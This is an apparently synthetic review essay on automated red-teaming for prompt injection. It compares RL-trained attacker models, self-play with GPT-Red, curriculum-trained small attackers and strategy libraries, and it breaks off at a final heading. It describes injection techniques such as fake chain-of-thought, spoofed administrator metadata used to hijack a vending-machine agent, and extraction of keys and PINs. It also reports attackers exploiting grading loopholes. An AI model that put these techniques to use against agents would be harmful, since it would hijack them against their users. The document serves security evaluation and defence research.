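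Wen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward for variety. They tested four measures: BLEU, which looks for shared word sequences; BERTScore and an embedding distance, which compare meaning; and the GPT-4o-mini judge. Each reward improved the score on its own measure, and the ASR stayed at 97% or higher.

Reading the attacks, however, showed that the underlying strategy was still the same. With the BLEU reward, the attacker changed capital letters and swapped words. With a reward for differences in meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same core injection.

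The GPT-4o-mini judge did not detect this, classing only 1% of pairs as the same strategy after the attacker was trained with the embedding reward. It had also scored the attacker's plain goals, which use no technique, at 0%, so it was probably responding to wording or subject matter. A suite that measures variety in any of these ways can contain hundreds of attacks that count as different but all test one weakness.

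Other work is a little more hopeful about variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a diversity reward over several successive attacks and brought variety back to nearly the level of simple prompting. It prints sample attacks as well as scores because diversity is hard to measure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also appeared to be more diverse.

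Different seeds can produce different strategies, so running the training several times may be a better source of variety than a diversity reward. Wen and colleagues show examples of strategies that differ between seeds but don't count how many distinct strategies a set of runs would find.

### What to keep after training

The attacker's weights are the most flexible thing to keep, because they can generate attacks for new scenarios. They also need few queries once trained. PISmith's training took 15,000 queries to the defender, and after that the attacker needed ten per test case, while PAIR averaged about 44. PISmith therefore uses fewer queries in total than PAIR after roughly 440 cases, and any later suite for the same defender adds to the saving. Old weights are also worth running against a new defender, but given the GPT-5 column above, their failure shouldn't be taken as evidence that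 the defender is robust.

The prompt template belongs with the weights, since the attacker learned to write in response to it. RL-Hammer's template contains only the attacker's goal. PISmith's templates also describe the user's task and where the injection will appear, so the attacker can tailor its text to the scenario. But they also suggest a pretext or a tone, which may narrow the range of attacks before training begins. A template is of little use without the trained weights. Before training, RL-Hammer's base model had an ASR of at most 3% against every model in the table above.

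A tester who has the template, the scenarios and the training code can train a new attacker for a new defender. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defence, used RL-Hammer to train attackers against GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6 Luna, again pairing each main target with an easier one. It counts an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call names the attacker's tool. Wen and colleagues also required the right parameters, so success rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

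Logged attacks are the easiest to reuse. A tester can replay the successful ones after each update to check whether old weaknesses remain, or try them on other defenders. Wen and colleagues note that some of their attackers converged so far that a tester could discard the model and wrap any goal in its learned opening and closing text. That saves computation but turns the attacker into a static template. Logs can also supply training data for defences, although thousands of variants of one technique may add very little. The log should record the defender's version, the harness settings and the judging rule, because an attack that succeeds under one set of conditions may fail under another.

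## An attacker trained against many defenders: OpenAI's GPT-Red

RL-Hammer's attackers mostly failed against models they hadn't trained on. One possible remedy is to train a single attacker against many models, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. They started from the weights of GPT-5.5, their best model at the time, and trained it against a collection of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run, and few other organisations could repeat it at that scale.

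OpenAI uses GPT-Red to test how easily an attacker can hijack its models and to write attacks for training new ones, including GPT-5.6. These uses conflict because a model trained on an attacker's output will probably do well when the same attacker tests it.

### The self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and the defenders train at the same time, each against the other's current behaviour. One round goes as follows:

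1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
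4. The program checks whether the submitted attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the valid attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. It rewards the attacker if the attack reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 3 is the main difference from RL-Hammer, which writes an injection in a single attempt and gets feedback only afterwards on whether it worked. GPT-Red can test drafts against the defender before settling on an attack. It saves its drafts as files, and a tool runs a draft against the defender and returns what the defender did. The tool may also return the probabilities of the defender's tokens and feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can write code that tries many variants of an attack at once. In one test, it found a defender's secret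 PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over successive queries.

An attacker that can query the defender may learn how to find out what works on a given model, while one that can't query can only learn which texts tend to work. The first skill seems more likely to carry over to a new model. Queries also help an attacker that hasn't been trained. Wallace and colleagues gave such an attacker a fixed number of queries on direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. It succeeded more often when it made the queries in sequence and saw each result than when it made independent attempts, especially when it was allowed more queries.

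The defender's reward depends partly on finishing the user's task, so a defender can't score well by refusing to read its email. The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't zero-sum, since an attack can fail even when the defender also fails to finish the task.

Wallace and colleagues made most of the environments by taking ordinary training tasks and giving the attacker one place to write. These environments cover web browsing, email and calendars, arbitrary function calls and coding. In some, the attacker has to submit an image, such as a doctored receipt or a banner on a web page. Reusing training tasks is an efficient way to get scenarios with realistic user tasks, and the supply grows as OpenAI adds tasks for its production models. However, GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

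### Checks for invalid attacks

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including tricks that exploit flaws in the test instead of weaknesses in the defender. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but can't change how the agent's search tool works. If the program let GPT-Red rewrite the whole search response, GPT-Red could succeed in ways that no outsider could copy.

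Wallace and colleagues therefore combine ordinary code with language-model judges to enforce the rules. An attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces, or stay within a maximum length. An image that replaces one in a document must preserve the facts the user's task depends on. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no plausible user would have. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it, because the answer would tell the user nothing new.

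Other loopholes are in the grading. In one direct-injection scenario, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code would count as a violation. A model that complies hasn't been hijacked in any useful sense. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

One of the six sets of direct injections OpenAI uses to test GPT-5.6 comes from an attacker that specialised in such edge cases, so some apparent failures on that set may be grading problems. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a later version of these environments whose grading is less ambiguous and harder to exploit.

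A suite needs such checks even if nobody uses it for training. Invalid successes inflate the ASR, and a trained attacker produces more of them once it has found a loophole in the grading, as did the attacker that learned to repeat a string against StruQ. A loophole can also hide differences between defenders, because it may work equally well on strong and weak ones.

The checks can make mistakes too. Wallace and colleagues judged theirs highly effective after a qualitative review but give no error rate. A tester who copies the method should label a sample by hand and count the invalid attacks the checks accepted and the valid ones they rejected.

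### From one defender to many

Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller runs on direct injections. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Early attacks included crude attempts to override the developer's instructions. "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own, appeared later.

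An attacker in such a cycle might forget old strategies as it learns new ones, and end up good only against the latest defender. To test for this, the team saved copies (checkpoints) of both models during training and matched attackers against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender checkpoint, old or new, so this attacker was accumulating skill. But the defenders were all checkpoints of one model from one run, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the attacker would do against an unrelated model.

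Attackers trained against a defender that doesn't learn did worse. Their attacks worked mainly on that defender, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported something similar for jailbreaks with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. However, the paper measured diversity by how similar the attacks were in meaning, so attacks that share a technique can still count as diverse.

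In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, GPT-Red's attacks often collapsed onto a narrow class, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders helped, especially defenders that were robust to different types of attack. Because no single attack beats every defender in such a mixture, the attacker has an incentive to look for each one's particular weakness.

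To test whether the attacker tailors its strategies to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found on each one against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and they conclude that the attacker had tailored its strategies. Another possible explanation is that an attack found on a weak model fails on a tougher one whatever its strategy. The evidence for tailoring is strongest when attacks found on either of two defenders fail on the other, because a difference in toughness alone would mostly cause failures in one direction.

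If the attacks are tailored, training against many defenders produces a more adaptable attacker but not necessarily more portable attacks. A tester who stores only GPT-Red's successful attacks would then still have attacks matched to particular models. Some do transfer. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions that weren't part of that training. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, at up to nearly double the rate, so replaying them is mostly useful for testing old models.

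The evidence in this part of the paper is fairly thin. The paper gives no figures for the comparison with attacker-only training, and it observed the collapse against a single defender only in preliminary runs. Both findings fit RL-Hammer's transfer results, which makes them less likely to be wrong, but neither shows how many defenders are enough or how different they need to be.

Every defender the paper names in its "diverse population" is an OpenAI model, and these models probably share training data and methods. It is unclear whether GPT-Red would do well against Claude or Gemini.

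### Tests outside the training environments

The best-known result comes from a replica of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, whose scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

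Training explains only part of the large gap between GPT-Red and the humans. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without querying the defender did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it had the query tool. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, so its training also helped.

The meaning of the 13% is less clear. The announcement counts scenarios, whereas the paper reports the same comparison as average ASR. If the 13% is an average over individual human attempts, it could be far below the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. GPT-5.1 also may not have been a new defender, because GPT-Red trained against past OpenAI models. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red's attacks work in new scenarios, but weaker evidence that they work on new models.

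Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general. People might find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't found. The competition couldn't show this advantage because it fixed the scenarios and goals beforehand.

A second test used ten held-out data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red worked in an unfamiliar harness that let it choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. The team ran GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 three times each. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but a suite of only easy tasks would not have shown GPT-Red's advantage.

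The most realistic target was Vendy, an agent made by the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals:

- to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- to cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three goals, using false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards are in testing.

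The vending machine case shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent, but it covers only one agent and has no human or untrained attacker for comparison. The result also depends heavily on the simulation. A real attacker might build one for a product with a public interface, but would rarely have one that closely mirrors the target and displays its tool calls.

### The hold-outs for GPT-5.6

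OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues set aside several kinds of test material, shown here with the results for indirect injections:

| Hold-out | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of attacks | The attack texts | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
| One dataset from each domain, such as web search | The tasks and scenarios | OpenAI's red-teaming | Over 50% resisted |
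| All of agentic coding | The whole domain | OpenAI's red-teaming | Over 50% resisted |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | The scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking live | ASR below 4% |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | The attack texts and scenarios | People | All resisted |

The team tried each attack several times on a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A random split would have made the test easier, because it would have included as many weak attacks as the training set.

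Resistance on the first three hold-outs ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so nearly half the attacks on the worst one still counted as successes. Some of those successes may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noisy labels and ambiguous cases keep any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

The ASR below 4% measures something different from the ASRs on the first three hold-outs, which contain difficult cases that the team set aside on purpose. In the replicated competition, OpenAI defines ASR as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, so it is an average over everything GPT-Red tried, including early drafts that it would never have submitted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for the three versions of the model as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94%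 for Luna.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate on GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios it broke, while its rate of under 4% on GPT-5.6 is the share of queries that succeeded, so the two can't be compared directly. If all scenarios were equally hard and queries were independent, a success rate of 3.77% per query would break about half the scenarios within 18 queries each. The share would be much lower if a few weak scenarios produced all the successes. A suite with an attacker like GPT-Red should therefore report both the per-scenario and per-query rates.

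The trend between models is easier to interpret, because Wallace and colleagues used the same measure throughout. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But the earlier models had also had some of this kind of training, since precursors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onward according to the paper, or from GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

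Direct injections show the largest gains. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Sol failed 0.05% of the time against GPT-Red's direct injections as a whole. OpenAI also reports that general capabilities didn't suffer and that the model didn't start refusing more legitimate requests, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain the gains.

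### The circularity objection

OpenAI built the attacker, the defenders and most of the tests, and it trained GPT-5.6 on the attacker's output. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to resist GPT-Red without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. This possibility weakens the claim that GPT-5.6 is robust, and the hold-outs only partly address it. It doesn't affect the vending-machine result or the success against GPT-5.1, because they measure the attacker's strength.

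Holding out the stronger attacks shows that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise its training texts. But GPT-Red wrote both halves of the split, and the same technique can appear in a weak version in one half and a strong version in the other, so the split tests resistance to better-executed attacks but not to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The held-out datasets and the coding domain are more informative. If a model had only learned to distrust odd text in search results, that would have helped it little in a coding task. GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks there, so its robustness doesn't depend on the tasks it trained on, though it could still depend on the style of OpenAI's attackers.

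The replicated competition is the only one of the five in which the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6, yet it does the least to answer the objection. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender was the last to train. In the smaller self-play runs, the attacker's success rate fell at this point and recovered after further training. The under-4% figure may have been measured during such a dip. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes this test much better than a replay, but its weights didn't change. A fairer test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure again.

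The human attacks come from outside OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But they are fixed, and people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the much weaker GPT-5.1. Among the direct-injection test sets, Tensor Trust, a set of human-written attacks from an online game, is also fixed and from outside OpenAI. The other five all come from OpenAI's own attackers. None of the hold-outs uses an independent attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6.

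Before adding the GPT-Red results, OpenAI had reported scores on a fixed set of known injections in search and function calling. Sol failed 9.0% of these, Terra 5.4% and Luna 10.3%, all higher than their failure rates against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 may be better at resisting the attacker it trained with than other attacks. But the fixed set may contain stronger attacks on average than GPT-Red's drafts, and the scenarios also differ, so these results are only weak support for the objection.

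The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the same objection applies. A score this close to 100% leaves little room to distinguish later models from Astra. If developers keep training new models against a trained attacker, it can become less useful as a test, much as a template does.

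For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that hadn't supplied any training data. It also used multi-turn attackers quite different from those in training, and Astra did better against them than earlier models. These tests address circularity more directly than any automated hold-out for GPT-5.6, although they cover only jailbreaks and still rely largely on in-house work. For prompt injection, OpenAI also tested Astra with Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in such attacks.

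OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't check its results directly, but they can attack the same models with their own tools. GPT-Red's average success rate was slightly lower against Luna than against Terra, while the independently trained attackers in *Climbing the Hill* broke Luna far more often than Terra.

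## A small attacker retrained from one target model to the next

Few organisations could afford to train something like GPT-Red. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, against a series of targets, each harder to attack than the last. They started each stage from the weights the previous one had produced. They changed only the target between stages, keeping the same training algorithm (PISmith), scenarios and attacker prompt template.

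This is a form of curriculum learning, the common practice of training a model on easy tasks before hard ones. Here the tasks stay fixed and the defenders become harder to attack.

### Why an attacker needs a first success

PISmith gives extra weight to rare successes, but the attacker learns only from mixed groups, which contain both a success and a failure. Training it directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra produced no successes to reinforce, and it ended with a 0% success rate on both.

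The table applies the formula from the opening section, $1-(1-s)^K-s^K$, to groups of eight. The last column assumes one group for each of the 180 GitHub scenarios in AgentDyn, which Yin and colleagues used for training.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Probability of a mixed group | Mixed groups in one pass over 180 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | about 103 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | about 14 |
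| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 or 2 |

When $s$ is small, the probability is close to $8s$, so an attacker that succeeds a tenth as often gets about a tenth as many useful groups. An attacker that fails 99 times in 100 is a poor red-teamer, but every pass still gives it some useful groups to learn from.

### A cheap test before each stage

Before each stage, the team freezes the current attacker and runs it against the proposed next target on the training scenarios. If any attack succeeds, training can go ahead. If none does, they need an easier target in between, and they choose the most robust candidate that the frozen attacker can beat at least once. If there isn't one, the procedure stops.

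They report this test for two attackers that were candidates for training against Terra, each given ten attempts at every training scenario. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano, a small older model, had no success in 1,800 attempts. An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and then Luna had an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1%, or roughly 34 successes across 11 scenarios. Those successes were enough for training against Terra to start from, and after that training the second attacker's ASR@10 on the same scenarios was 58.3%.

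The test took 1,800 queries per attacker, compared with about 15,000 for a complete training run in the original PISmith paper. But it is a rough test. An attacker with a 0.001 chance of success in every scenario would fail all 1,800 attempts about one time in six, and Yin and colleagues note that no successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't mean the chance is zero. The published measurements also include only one clear pass and one clear fail, so they don't show how few successes would be enough.

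### The effect of the target sequence

After training each attacker on the GitHub scenarios, the team tested it on all 560 AgentDyn cases, with ten injections per case. In this table, the last model in each sequence is the final training target.

| Training sequence | Tested against | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
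| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

A badly chosen first target can cause the attacker to fail against later ones. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the ASR@10 against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, even though the attacker had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out Luna similarly hurt the attack on Terra. RL-Hammer, which trains against an easy and a robust target at once, also scored 0% against both GPT-5.6 models. Its easy target was Llama 3.1 8B, and attacks that work on such a weak model probably have little in common with those that work on Luna.

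One example in the paper suggests why GPT-4o-mini was such a bad first target. The attacker trained on it ordered the agent to drop the user's task. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the attacker's goal as part of it, and later attackers refined that approach. If robust models mainly reject text that openly contradicts the user, the first attacker had learned a tactic that would never earn reward against them. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single scenario.

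All three attackers in the successful sequence used the same basic idea, so later training may have refined that technique without adding others. Yin and colleagues don't measure how varied the attacks are. They also report no repeated runs, and an attacker that depends on finding a few early successes could do much better or worse with another random seed.

Training on Terra didn't make the attacker forget Luna. Its ASR@10 against Luna actually rose from 87.5% to 93.8%.

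### Why ten attempts reached only 45% of scenarios

If every scenario were equally hard, an attacker with an ASR@1 of 18.3% would have an ASR@10 of

$$1-(1-0.183)^{10} \approx 0.87.$$

The observed figure against Terra was 45.0%. The ten injections for a scenario are independent samples from the same frozen attacker, so the shortfall must come from differences between scenarios. All ten injections failed against Terra in 308 of the 560 scenarios. In the other 252, an average of about 41% succeeded.

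Some of these differences are between AgentDyn's three domains, with an ASR@10 of 58.3% on GitHub, 45.0% on daily life and 31.7% on shopping. But using each domain's own ASR@1 lowers the prediction only from 87% to about 80%, so most of the variation is between scenarios in the same domain. Terra may almost never carry out some of the attacker's goals, or this attacker's technique may not suit those goals.

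Giving the same attacker ten more attempts would therefore probably add less than trying a different attacker. Hardly any scenario has a risk close to 18.3%. Users face a much higher risk in the weak scenarios, but may be fairly safe from this particular attacker in scenarios that resisted every attempt.

The overall ASR includes the GitHub scenarios from training. On the other two domains combined, ASR@10 was about 39% against Terra and 93% against Luna, so the attacker hadn't just memorised its training cases.

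The attacker also worked on AgentDojo without being trained on it. The Slack scenarios were the easiest, with an ASR@10 of 91.4% against Terra, and the office workspace was the hardest, at 17.7%. The paper describes AgentDojo as having 629 cases, but its overall rates of 72.5% for Luna's attacker and 29.9% for Terra's match the results for the individual environments only if the workspace has about 560 cases instead of 240. With the original case counts, the overall rates would be about 78% and 36%, so the team probably ran a later, larger version.

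### Reuse on new models without retraining

Yin and colleagues then froze the attacker they had trained up to Terra and ran it against six models it had never trained on. One was a version of Qwen3.6 27B trained with SecOPD, a defence that teaches the model to resist adaptive injections.

| Defender | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10, GitHub only | ASR@10, shopping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
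| Qwen3.6 27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had an ASR@10 of at most 0.2% on these six models. AgentDyn's static template scored 0% on five of them and 3.6% on the one with SecOPD. The trained attacker found weaknesses in all six that the static template had mostly missed.

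Changing both the model and the domain can make an attacker much less effective. Against GPT-6 Luna, the ASR@10 was 80.0% on GitHub but 15.0% on shopping. A tester who had tried only shopping scenarios would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash resist attack.

The same attacker's ASR@10 fell from 93.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna to 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna, but the attacker had trained against the older model and not the newer one. The drop therefore doesn't establish that GPT-6 Luna is about twice as robust. Some of it may be a real improvement, but this comparison can't show how much.

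### Reuse as a starting point

The frozen attacker comfortably passed the pre-stage test against Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, so Yin and colleagues trained it further on that model, again using only the GitHub scenarios. They then ran the new attacker, without more training, against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported was better at resisting prompt injection. Each cell gives ASR@1 and then ASR@10.

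| Attacker | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |
| Trained up to Terra | 14.2% / 35.5% | 6.7% / 22.0% |
| Then trained on Muse Spark 1.2 | 61.9% / 82.3% | 45.4% / 73.9% |

One more training stage raised the ASR@10 on Muse Spark 1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. The gain extended beyond the training scenarios, with the rate on shopping alone rising from 25.0% to 74.4%. Because the team reused the old weights (a "warm start"), they also didn't have to work out a new sequence of targets. For comparison, they didn't train an untrained attacker directly on Muse Spark 1.2. It would probably have stalled as it did on Luna, since it had no success against Muse Spark 1.2 on the GitHub scenarios.

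The results for version 1.3 support Meta's claim of an improvement, but how large it appears depends on the attacker. The upgrade cut ASR@10 by 38% for the attacker trained up to Terra, but by only 10% for the one trained on version 1.2. A developer who tested an upgrade with a loosely matched attacker could easily overestimate the improvement.

The success rate of a frozen attacker can greatly understate what it would achieve after a little adaptation. On the GitHub scenarios, the attacker's ASR@10 was 6.1% at the start of the Terra stage and 58.3% at the end. A tester who measured only the frozen attacker would have missed most of the weakness that this method could find.

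This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford a training stage against Sol, so they tested it only with the attacker whose training had ended with Terra. That attacker had an ASR@1 of 2.9% and an ASR@10 of 7.3%, and going from five attempts to ten added just 1.6 percentage points. Sol may be much more robust than Terra, but on the GitHub scenarios the attacker started with an ASR@10 of 16.7% against Sol, well above the 6.1% it had against Terra before it learned to beat that model.

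Further training would probably raise the rate against Sol too, though the published results don't show by how much.

Anyone who wants to repeat this on later models should keep the attacker's weights from every stage, because nobody can rebuild the sequence from the beginning once a provider retires GPT-5-nano or Luna.

### OpenAI's failure rates for the same models

These results look hard to square with OpenAI's. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, and OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-Red that Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections. On a fixed set of attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, OpenAI reports that all three models resisted about 99.9% or more. But the tests with GPT-Red differ from those in *Climbing the Hill* in almost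 every respect:

| | OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red | *Climbing the Hill* |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Sol, Terra and Luna for indirect injections, Sol alone for the 0.05% | Luna and Terra after training on each, Sol without training |
| Benchmark | A replica of a 2025 competition for indirect injections, chat scenarios for direct ones | AgentDyn and AgentDojo, indirect injections only |
| Attacker | Could query the defender and revise, but GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks | Couldn't query during the test, but had trained against Luna and Terra |
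| Attempts | Successes divided by all queries, including drafts | Successes per finished injection, or scenarios broken within ten |
| Reasoning effort | Roughly high | Medium |
| Safeguards | No system-level protections | Any protections built into the public API |

Yin and colleagues name the models without a version date, which leaves some doubt about which versions they mean. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August updates, July and August versions of Sol and Luna were in use side by side.

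Reasoning effort explains little of the gap, at least for Terra. When Yin and colleagues raised it from medium to high, the ASR@10 on AgentDyn fell only from 45.0% to 43.6%. Safeguards don't explain the gap either, since any protections in the API would have lowered the success rates in *Climbing the Hill*.

The way of counting could explain a lot, because GPT-Red's average over all queries doesn't show how many scenarios it broke.

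The order of training probably matters too, because each test favours the side that trained last. OpenAI tested a defender that had learned from the attacker, while Yin and colleagues tested Luna and Terra with an attacker that had learned from the defender.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. They show that an outsider with API access can exceed OpenAI's low rates, but not that a 4-billion-parameter model is a better attacker than GPT-Red. Luna and Terra also rank in opposite orders in the two sets, so someone choosing between these models from GPT-Red's results alone would have had no reason to avoid Luna.

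### The disagreement over transfer

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often generalise poorly to new models. But *Climbing the Hill*, which came out a month later and shares three authors with that paper, describes strong transfer.

Much of the disagreement is about what success rate counts as good. The August paper relies on RL-Hammer, whose attackers had an average single-attempt success rate (ASR@1) of 26% against models they hadn't trained on. The average ASR@1 for the six new models in *Climbing the Hill* is 28%. That is poor compared with the 87% that RL-Hammer's attackers reached against their own targets, but impressive compared with an untrained attacker, which almost never succeeds. The headline range of 21.8% to 95.4% is based on up to ten attempts per scenario.

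The newer attacker faced a harder test than RL-Hammer, so their averages don't show that the two are equally strong. The newer attacker was tested on AgentDyn against more recent models, while RL-Hammer's transfer results come from the simpler InjecAgent. However, none of the six new models is a Claude model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the hardest for RL-Hammer's attackers to transfer to.

Training on several targets may well help. Wang and colleagues say GPT-Red generalises better because it trained against diverse defenders, and training against three models in sequence gives some of that diversity with far fewer resources. But Yin and colleagues didn't test their earlier attackers, trained on GPT-5-nano alone or on GPT-5-nano and Luna, against the six new models. The improvement could therefore come from the number of targets, Terra's robustness or more training.

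Their own pre-stage tests also support the August claim. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano never succeeded against Terra, and the one trained up to Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. If attackers reliably transferred to tougher models, retraining them on a sequence of targets would have been unnecessary.

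## Keeping written strategies instead of model weights: PIMiner and AHA

Retraining keeps an attacker up to date, but what the attacker learns stays in its weights, where people can't read it and other attackers can't use it. A tester can instead keep a strategy library, a written store of attack techniques with notes on where each works and fails. PIMiner (Wang et al., August 2026) builds such a library. AHA, introduced in *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026), also stores an explanation of why each attack worked and what evidence would refute that explanation.

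### How PIMiner builds its library

PIMiner doesn't train a model. Its components are separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and run on Claude Opus 4.7 by default. The library starts out with only a blank template. Given a set of scenarios and a target model, PIMiner works as follows:

1. A router picks up to three strategy files that seem to suit the scenario and the target. If none does, it picks the blank template.
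2. An attacker reads those files and writes an injection. If the injection fails, the attacker notes why and tries again, up to ten attempts in all.
3. PIMiner adds a short record of the finished scenario to a shared memory, which the attacker reads in later scenarios against the same target.
4. After the last scenario, a digester reviews all the successes and failures and updates the library.

Each strategy file has the same main fields:

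| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Target scope | Models on which the strategy has worked, probably works or hasn't been shown to work, with references to the runs |
| Task scope | The tasks, attacker goals and insertion points it suits |
| Distinction | How it differs from similar strategies |
| Template | The technique as a series of abstract steps |
| Examples | Each recorded success in full, with an explanation |
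| Known failures | Conditions under which it fails |
| Starting notes | How to begin, and what to change after a failure |

The digester sorts successful attacks by mechanism, not by wording. When the mechanism is already known, it adds the attack as an example to an existing file and may widen the file's stated scope. It creates a new file only when the mechanism is new.

If a strategy keeps failing where its file predicted success, the digester narrows the strategy's scope by downgrading the prediction and recording the conditions of the failure. For example, the file on imitating a new message from the user includes a note that the usual form of this attack fails on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even a run without any successes can improve the library this way, though every change must cite a recorded example.

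### PIMiner's results on new models

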